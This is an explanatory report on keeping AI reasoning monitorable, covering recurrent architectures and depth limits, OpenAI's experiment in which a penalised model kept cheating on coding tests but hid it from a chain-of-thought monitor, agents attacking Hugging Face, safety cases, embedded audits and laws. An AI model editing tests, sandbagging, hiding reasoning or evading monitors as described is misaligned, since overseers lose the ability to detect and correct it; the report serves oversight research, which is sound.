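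They calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each can handle. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger figure. A model with more parameters doesn't necessarily have a higher bound. Their automatic calculator gave 4,096 steps for a 91-billion-parameter design that uses a small part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These are the most steps a model could take without writing anything down, and it may use far fewer.

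### Loops and latent reasoning

Recurrent depth raises the limit on how many steps a model can compute before its next token, since each extra loop adds more. Latent reasoning can raise that limit much further. In Coconut, a research design from Meta, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so it can reason at length without producing any text.

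*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, explains how to count depth in such designs. The table applies the method to a hypothetical model in which an ordinary pass through the layers has a depth of 10,000.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Text | 10,000 steps |
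| Looped transformer that runs every layer four times per token | Internal states, until the next token | 40,000 steps |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 rounds | Internal states, from one round to the next | 10 million steps |
| Memory of internal states that the model keeps between tasks | Stored internal states | No fixed limit |

Developers have commercial reasons to use these designs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) adds that rerunning layers needs no extra memory, and that internal states can hold more information than words. As its title suggests, developers can add recurrence to a model after its initial training, so an inspector who looked only at the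 original design would miss it.

The number of loops is also easy to change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…*, an essay from September 2026, gives the example of Huginn, a research model that rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use that many effectively afterwards. A developer could therefore pass an inspection with two loops and raise the number when a competitor released a better model, so a depth limit has to apply to the model as people run it.

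It's unclear how many loops developers would want to use. Huginn averaged 32 in training, but two later systems, Ouro and Loopie, used four and two, according to a literature survey that an AI model compiled for the essay. More loops may not be worth the computing power, though the largest of these models is probably far smaller than a frontier model.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised bad thoughts

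The case for leaving the chain of thought out of training rests on how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the result, the model gains nothing by keeping a bad intention out of its written reasoning. If a grader also penalises the model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

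In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model's chain of thought is worth protecting. While OpenAI's most advanced model of the time was in training, it found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

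The researchers then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks that deliberately left it able to edit the tests it had to pass, although its instructions forbade this. They could count how often it cheated by undoing the edits and running the original tests. When they rewarded the model only for passing, it cheated more and more, and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case.

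In the next run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions than the first model and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Without the separate count, the researchers would have seen a model that did well and rarely triggered the monitor.

Early in training, the penalty only helped, and the hiding began later. On real tasks, developers usually do not know how much cheating actually occurs, so they cannot tell when to stop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning somewhat weaker or more expensive models, to leave the chain of thought alone.

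The experiment used strong, deliberate pressure and very simple cheating, and the monitor could not see the model's actions. More complicated misbehaviour may be hard to carry out without writing about it. The result shows that penalties can ruin the signal, but not how much pressure that takes.

The pressure may come from ordinary product decisions. A company that shows users the model's reasoning will want that reasoning to follow its content rules, and one that wants to save money may penalise long reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from such pressure, and has since tried not to supervise the chain of thought.

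### From warning to industry norm

The joint paper of July 2025, which Pachocki co-wrote, listed new architectures and direct training on the chain of thought among the threats to monitorability. It also listed two less obvious threats. Reasoning could drift away from readable English as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and training a model's final answers to look good could also change its reasoning, since the same network produces both.

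The paper recommended that developers create good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It did not propose any bans. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability had fallen during training, or document why it had gone ahead with an architecture whose reasoning monitors could not read. The paper also allowed for cases where a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

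In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's brief came closer to a design rule by recommending that developers "all else equal" avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, and prefer architectures that need it for long reasoning until tools for reading a model's internals are as informative as the chain of thought. So by the summer of 2026 the industry had stated a preference, but no developer had promised to keep within a specific limit.

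### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, but was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable. The publication compared the technique with the one behind Huginn, which the joint paper had cited as an example of an architecture that could harm monitorability.

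Many safety researchers reacted with alarm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed "one of the few redlines" that AI companies recognise. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the choice was "potentially reckless", and noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July. Many people in the field believed they had agreed on such a redline, but Adler's phrase is stronger than anything in the joint paper or the Forum's brief.

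Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He was referring to the depth of the computation graph, the network of calculations behind each token, which is roughly what Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure. By his account, Astra is far below the millions of steps in the table. The September essay argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, similarly notes that loops don't by themselves suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger also reduces its need to write.

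But a factor of two isn't negligible. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models had barely grown in recent years, and estimates that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary scaling. Outsiders also could not check Pachocki's statement, because OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4 or explained how it counted.

Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, with careful technical specifications as well as political will. Korbak's proposed commitment never to train a recurrent model at frontier scale came out of the same exchange. The case for a joint commitment is strong if loops save nearly as much computing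 power as the studies suggest, because a company that gave them up alone would have much higher costs than its rivals.

### Checking a limit before training

A depth limit has one advantage that no test of outcomes can match: an inspector can apply it before the model exists. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

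Width here is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a planned model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. If the developer runs half of the layers four times, the effective number of layers rises to 250 and the depth to 21,500. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text whose depth exceeds 17,000, so a limit of 17,000 would allow the first plan and stop the second before the developer had spent anything on training.

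Calculating a model's depth requires deciding which outputs count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this takes judgement. Redwood Research counts any text whose meaning the model originally learned from human writing, even if later training has garbled it. Its measure also gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of some long but trivial calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its own definition. A depth limit would also have permitted OpenAI's experiment of March 2025, because training on the chain of thought doesn't raise depth.

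Companies regard their architectures as trade secrets, which makes claims about them harder to check. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the dispute began, would have outside evaluators verify companies' reports on depth without seeing the designs. The evaluators would interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, since it's cheaper to abandon a design early. Such checks could work quite well for architecture, because it would be difficult to build a very deep model without many engineers knowing.

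### Accidental training on reasoning

Interviews would not have caught the breaches of the other proposed rule, because the companies did not know about them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal while Anthropic trained its model Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

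OpenAI had a similar accident. It built an automatic detector for training on the chain of thought, ran it over past training and found that some of the AI graders that help set rewards had been able to read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm, because the graders' scores were much the same with and without the reasoning and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

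Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. According to the review, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused, but OpenAI's tests could miss one kind of damage. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only then. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in average scores. In a run of 100 million attempts, however, the model would be penalized 1,500 times for mentioning it. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to keep quiet about something of this kind. Outsiders can't narrow this down much because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

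These accidents weaken the claim that design rules are easy to follow, since two leading companies broke a rule they intended to keep. They also suggest a way to enforce that rule, because training records can show whether a grader received the reasoning text, and OpenAI's detector finds such cases automatically. A regulator could require every developer to run a similar detector and let an auditor inspect the results.

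Even perfect compliance with this rule might not be enough. The reviewer warns against focusing on it too heavily, because a model can pick up bad behavior from an older model whose outputs it is trained on, and training on final answers can also affect its reasoning. Either could matter more than a small accidental violation of the rule.

### What a design rule would leave alone

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lower monitorability to growing capability, which no architecture rule can prevent. A network can learn to do more with the same number of steps, just as a chess player learns with practice to see more moves ahead in the same time.

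*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth…*, a critical analysis of OpenAI's statements, measured the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. Astra managed tasks about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, could complete, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The analysis concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to what a model can do without written reasoning.

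Depth may still have mattered more than OpenAI suggests. Earlier research cited in the September essay found that models needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task they could manage without writing out their reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, which is close to the gap between Astra and GPT-4. The researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Redwood Research also thinks the public evidence is consistent with architecture being a significant cause. If architecture was a significant cause, a model could stay "within a factor of two" and still be much harder to monitor, so a useful limit would have to be tighter than that.

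A fixed line could also block designs that turn out to be safer. The joint paper called it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning directly could make the model behave much better, and warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form might rule this out. Looped models are another possible case. Researchers commenting on the essay reported that they could decode the internal state of some looped models after each loop into a likely next word, which is difficult in the middle of an ordinary network. One found that in Ouro the word stayed the same across all loops for more than 95% of tokens, so a monitor could concentrate on the rest. But a few of these researchers stressed that single words reveal much less than a written chain of thought.

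A regulator could handle such cases by making the limit a default with exemptions. Redwood Research's proposal goes partway toward this, since each company would publish in advance what test results would convince it that a deeper architecture had not reduced monitorability. A regulator could set that standard itself and forbid the architecture until the developer met it. Tests on small research models could provide some of the evidence before a full training run. But the regulator would need a test of monitorability that it trusted, and the lack of one was the original reason for restricting designs.

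## The case for requiring a safety argument and outside audit

A regulator that trusts neither the available tests of monitorability nor any particular design can still require the developer to explain why its monitoring is good enough, and let outsiders look for flaws in the explanation. The regulator then doesn't have to guess which signal or architecture will matter in two years. But it does have to judge an argument, which takes more skill than reading a test score or checking for banned techniques.

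### Claims, evidence and arguments

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a developer claims that whenever a coding agent uses a password nobody gave it, a responder will know within 15 minutes. As evidence, the developer staged 400 such incidents, and the alert arrived in time in 392 of them. In the argument, the developer has to explain why the staged incidents resemble real ones, why an agent that knew about the monitor would be no better at evading it, and why missing 2% is tolerable. A reviewer who discovers that all 400 incidents took place in one test environment has found a weakness in the argument, even though the numbers are correct.

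In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The approach has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Under these regimes, the regulator mostly sets goals and the operator argues that its own methods achieve them. Engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until the system is retired.

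AI developers tend to start their safety cases late in development. Feakins and colleagues criticize most work on AI safety cases for treating a finished model as safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step in that process. By the same reasoning, a monitoring case would begin before training, because early choices about architecture and rewards affect whether a monitor will have anything to read.

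### A safety case based on the chain of thought

The most detailed plan for a case that depends on reading a model's reasoning comes from Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. The roadmap starts from four arguments a developer can make, from the easiest to support to the hardest:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried.
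- Control: the model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could, but there is good evidence that it would not choose to.
- Deference: another AI system, which the developer has reason to trust, judges the model to be safe.

Companies have mostly relied on inability arguments, which get harder to make as models improve. Schulz proposes using chain-of-thought monitoring to support control arguments, and also trustworthiness arguments if extensive testing before release turns up no sign of bad intentions.

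The chain of thought is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. Models sometimes leave out a consideration that decided the answer, or write a justification afterwards. The roadmap relies on research by Emmons and colleagues, who found that this happens when a model doesn't need the text, and that current models report their steps faithfully when they do need it. Schulz therefore divides the case into two claims. The inability claim is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without written reasoning. The detection claim is that the monitor will catch the reasoning if the model writes it.

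Schulz's worked example is a model that copies itself out of the developer's servers. If both claims hold, any model that could do this would have to plan it in writing, and the monitor would flag the plan. The chain of thought doesn't have to be honest in general. The model can pad it with irrelevant text or do harmless work without writing anything, as long as it can't complete dangerous reasoning unseen.

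To test the inability claim, evaluators run the usual tests of dangerous capabilities but stop the model from reasoning in writing. They will overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it can still reason in its final answer. They will underestimate it if the model deliberately does badly, or if they cut the text too short, because producing even meaningless filler gives some models room for extra calculation. Underestimating is more dangerous because it makes the safety case look stronger than it is.

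For an agent, the test and the monitor must also cover the same channels. An agent can write notes in files, code and messages to other agents. If the evaluators removed all of these during the test, the monitor has to read all of them once the agent is deployed. Otherwise the agent can reason in a channel that neither the test nor the monitor covers.

Evaluators test the detection claim by helping the model hide its reasoning and checking whether the monitor still catches it. They start by telling the model about the monitor and end by training the model to evade it. In the experiments Schulz draws on, models evaded the monitor more successfully as they received more help, and with enough training they evaded it completely.

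Under Schulz's rule for prompts, a control case based on a monitor fails if any prompt lets the model evade that monitor, because a widely used model will probably come across similar text sooner or later. Training is harder to judge. The developer would have to show that the model's real training applied much less pressure to hide reasoning than the test did, and Schulz calls a rigorous comparison an open problem. The comparison would have to include pressure from accidents like those in which Anthropic and OpenAI exposed reasoning to graders. If a model can encode its reasoning, the developer must retrain it under less of this pressure or give up this type of case.

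Even a sound case of this kind covers only one danger. The developer has to write a separate case for any way the model could cause a catastrophe without readable reasoning.

### Which claim fails first

If models get better at reasoning without writing, the inability claim fails first. Suppose that planning an escape from the servers would take a skilled person an hour, and that the current model can do five minutes' worth of such work without writing. The developer then has a twelvefold margin. If each new model can do four times as much as the last, roughly the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the next model reaches 20 minutes, which cuts the margin to threefold, and the one after it reaches 80 minutes, which is more than the plan requires.

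The monitor might still catch 95% of the dangerous plans that models write down in tests, but the third model would no longer need to write such a plan down. A developer that retested only its monitor would see no change, so the detection claim would still look sound.

The real margin is probably smaller than this example suggests. Researchers often report the length of task that a model completes half the time, but saying that a model "cannot" complete a task requires a much lower success rate. An agent that succeeds in one attempt in a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Evaluators therefore need to measure low success rates, which takes many more runs.

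A developer could deal with this by stating in advance what test result would end the safety case and repeating the test on every new model, including those it uses only internally. If the safety case ended, the developer would have to give the model less access, rely on other signals or translate its hidden reasoning into text. Schulz discusses translation at length, but how to check that a translation is faithful is still an open question.

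### Letting outsiders in

A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses the tests, so most supporters of this approach want outsiders to examine both. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface before release. They could see how a model behaved, but not whether the company's internal monitors were switched on and working.

A company's summary figures can be accurate and still mislead, because a very small share of traffic can include the most dangerous work. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

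Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work, usually in a developer's offices, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. In an early example from March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found that the monitoring missed some kinds of agent traffic entirely, and that a flaw in how it classified traffic could hide more. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

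For the other assessment, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost around $400,000. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, so even on site they were limited by what OpenAI had recorded.

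Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, because companies change their monitoring so often that a one-off report soon goes out of date. Evaluators would publish detailed findings at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and it would have to give reasons for refusing access. Serious concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

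Bank and nuclear regulators already practise something similar, called continuous supervision. They can demand almost any document, question staff and decide what to investigate. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. This is expensive, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Continuous supervision is also harder to game than a fixed report, since the company can't be sure what the supervisor will ask.

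The main risk is capture. Supervisors who spend years alongside a company can come to share its outlook or start hoping for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators wait before joining a competitor of the company they assessed, which protects trade secrets. A similar wait before joining the assessed company would do more to protect evaluators' independence.

### Giving an outsider the power to stop work

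An embedded evaluator can investigate, warn and publish, but can't make the company stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this arrangement lacks most of what makes bank supervision work. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for funding, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately block what the bank wants to do.

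They propose creating an equivalent by contract. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay for a supervisory team inside each laboratory. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the laboratory's board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop a laboratory from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

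The contract would have to state what evidence justifies a stop and how long the stop lasts. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. To protect the first laboratory to sign, the powers over training and release would take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had joined.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work to another country. They see the contract as a way to build experience until legislation can replace it. The independent body doesn't exist yet. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

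Legal powers also do little good if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A supervisor with the power to stop work also needs good information to use it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the same information in May might not have stopped anything either. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their proposal assumes working technical monitoring.

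### What companies have promised

The closest thing most companies have published to a general safety argument is a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

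One criterion close to monitoring covers whether a company describes and justifies a method for ensuring that a safeguard can't fall below its required level unnoticed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 50%. G42, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere scored 25%, and Microsoft scored 10%. Amazon, xAI and Magic scored zero.

Even the highest-scoring companies left much unspecified. Google DeepMind's framework allowed for updating safety cases in response to monitoring after release, but only "if deemed necessary", whereas the previous version had said the company would update them. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards on deployed models, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Without such targets, it's hard to say what would count as falling below the required level.

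These scores describe published promises, which are all that an outsider can hold a company to, but a company's practice may be better or worse. The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic released a new version of its policy during the study.

### What the law requires

Most current rules and proposals for frontier AI combine a published argument with reports and some outside checking. The table groups them by the main duty each one imposes.

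| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Justify to the EU's AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable | Argument-based |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Argument-based, but loosely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, with effect from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Argument-based, but loosely |
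| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit | Argument-based, with audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside review | Argument-based, with audit |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Depends on the test for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Admit government evaluators and accept liability for some harms | Outside access and liability |

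The EU Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. For each model, a company that signs it must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A developer that relied on monitoring the chain of thought could include among those conditions how much unwritten reasoning would invalidate its safety case. The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators. It mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one possible safeguard but doesn't require it.

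SB 53 goes further on monitoring in one respect, by requiring developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, while the RAISE Act allows 72 hours for the incidents it covers. Both deadlines depend on the developer finding out, so a company whose monitor misses an incident has nothing to report. SB 53 also lets California fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises about monitoring vague.

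The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law. An auditor could confirm that a developer had published a framework and followed it without finding out whether the developer's monitors worked.

Federal law could still go in several directions. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that would have required audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The version introduced in July still required review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could in principle write more detailed rules on monitoring.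 The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it isn't yet clear what AI policy the new majority will pursue.

None of the laws already passed requires a monitor to deliver particular information with a stated accuracy, within a stated time and under severe conditions. The reported provisions of the three federal proposals don't either.

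### Persuasive but wrong

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, and outside advisers had approved it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers, including the probable cause of the fire, a fuel leak close to a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork.

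Safety engineers call this "paper safety". AI developers may be especially prone to it, because they have a strong commercial interest in the conclusion and know far more about the system than any reviewer. Feakins and colleagues found that one AI safety case template claimed a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence for the claim, but gave no argument for why that evidence was enough. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

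Defenders of safety cases can reply that a case may include function-based criteria. A regulator could require every monitoring case to show that the monitors meet set limits on recall, false alarms and response time when developers stage misbehaviour, even by agents that know about the monitors. If the required recall were 95%, a developer whose monitors reached only 70% could not make up the shortfall with argument. OpenAI plans to write a monitoring safety case for each workload, and such figures would fit naturally in those cases.

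Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change along with the system. But a regulator can set the required result and leave the developer free to choose and revise its argument for how it will achieve that result. British nuclear regulation works roughly this way. Operators write safety cases, and inspectors assess them using numerical targets for radiation doses and accident risks.

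Numerical criteria would not establish whether the staged misbehaviour resembles what a model would really do, and a developer could still argue persuasively that it does and be wrong. Embedded assessors could check this claim by staging their own incidents without telling the developer in advance what they would try.

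## Does written reasoning remain a usable signal?

A regulator can set a minimum recall only if someone can measure it, and researchers have measured the chain of thought more thoroughly than any other signal. Their results were mostly reassuring until the summer of 2026, but have been much less so since September. When instructed to, OpenAI's newest models can keep some kinds of misbehaviour out of their written reasoning, and a monitor that reads only that reasoning then misses it. A monitor that also sees the models' actions still catches nearly all the sabotage that OpenAI has staged, but OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test and hid it.

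### How researchers test a monitor

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Measuring this requires choosing something specific for the monitor to find. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., December 2025) proposes a narrower definition, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour. That accuracy depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, clear reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that cannot process French.

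To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer, and they can't look up what a model intended. Guan and colleagues get round this with three types of test:

- An intervention test changes one thing in the model's situation and looks for a change in its behaviour. For example, researchers tell a model that nobody will deploy it if it turns out to know a lot about cybersecurity. If it then gets many more cybersecurity questions wrong than it does without the warning, the warning must be the cause, and the monitor has to find signs of this in the reasoning.
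- A process test uses problems that have only a few possible solutions. If a maths problem requires one of a few theorems and the model solves it, the model must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence that it did.
- An outcome-property test uses a task whose result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

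Many of the tests ask monitors about harmless matters, such as which theorem the model chose, because a well-behaved model may misbehave too rarely for anyone to measure how visible its misbehaviour is. The researchers found some evidence that results on these harmless tests predict results on misbehaviour, at least for the models available at the time.

None of these tests requires the chain of thought to be a complete record of the model's thinking. OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why completeness is the wrong standard. An omission matters only if the monitor needed the missing step. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

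### The score and what it can hide

Guan and colleagues combine a monitor's two kinds of success in a single score:

g-mean² = recall × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly does not flag, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

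Suppose two monitors each review 100 sessions in which an agent misbehaved and 10,000 in which it did not.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 50 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 200 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Recall | 50% | 98% |
| True negative rate | 98% | 50% |
| g-mean² | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Monitor A misses half of the misbehaviour, while Monitor B misses almost none but overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms. A rule that set only a minimum g-mean² would treat them as equally good.

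The monitors that Guan and colleagues tested often had true negative rates close to 100%, so the score depended mostly on recall and barely reflected the reviewers' workload. At 80% recall, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 2% produces twenty times as many false alarms but lowers the score only from 0.799 to 0.784.

The researchers had a good reason to accept this weakness. The usual alternative, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are real, and precision depends on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.99 if half of the sessions are bad, but only about 0.17 if one session in a thousand is bad, because false alarms then greatly outnumber real alerts. Under F1, a model would therefore seem less monitorable simply because it misbehaved less often. G-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, which makes it suitable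 for comparing models, but a rule for a working monitor should set separate limits for recall and false alarms.

Chance can also distort intervention tests. Researchers run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, the model will sometimes make a few more errors with it, and the monitor is then scored as having missed an influence that didn't exist. In the original paper, this made monitorability appear to fall late in the training of one frontier model. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score, and they publish no score if fewer than 10% of the problems pass. The decline disappeared under this method because too few problems passed late in training to give a score.

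A developer may have no score to report because its model no longer misbehaves in the test. An information requirement has to count missing evidence as failure, so the developer would fail for having a well-behaved model. The developer can avoid this by instructing the model to misbehave and checking whether the monitor detects it, although a model may behave differently when instructed than it would on its own.

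### What researchers believed in early 2026

On their first set of models, Guan and colleagues found that monitors reading only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw all three generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability on average, even at the largest scale OpenAI had then reached. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

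Researchers also track two proxies that may give warning before monitors start to fail. The first is controllability, which is how far a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to. A model that can solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" might also be able to plan a theft without writing anything suspicious. The second is unwritten reasoning, which is what a model can work out without a chain of thought, and so without producing any reasoning text for a monitor to check. A model could be strong in one and weak in the other, so evaluators need to measure both.

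In March 2026, models seemed to have very little control over how they wrote their reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities had tested 13 models with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* puts the highest rate at 15.4%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 0.3% on chains of thought 10,000 characters long. In one case, GPT-5.2 broke an instruction not to write "XOR", remarked on its mistake and then wrote the word four more times.

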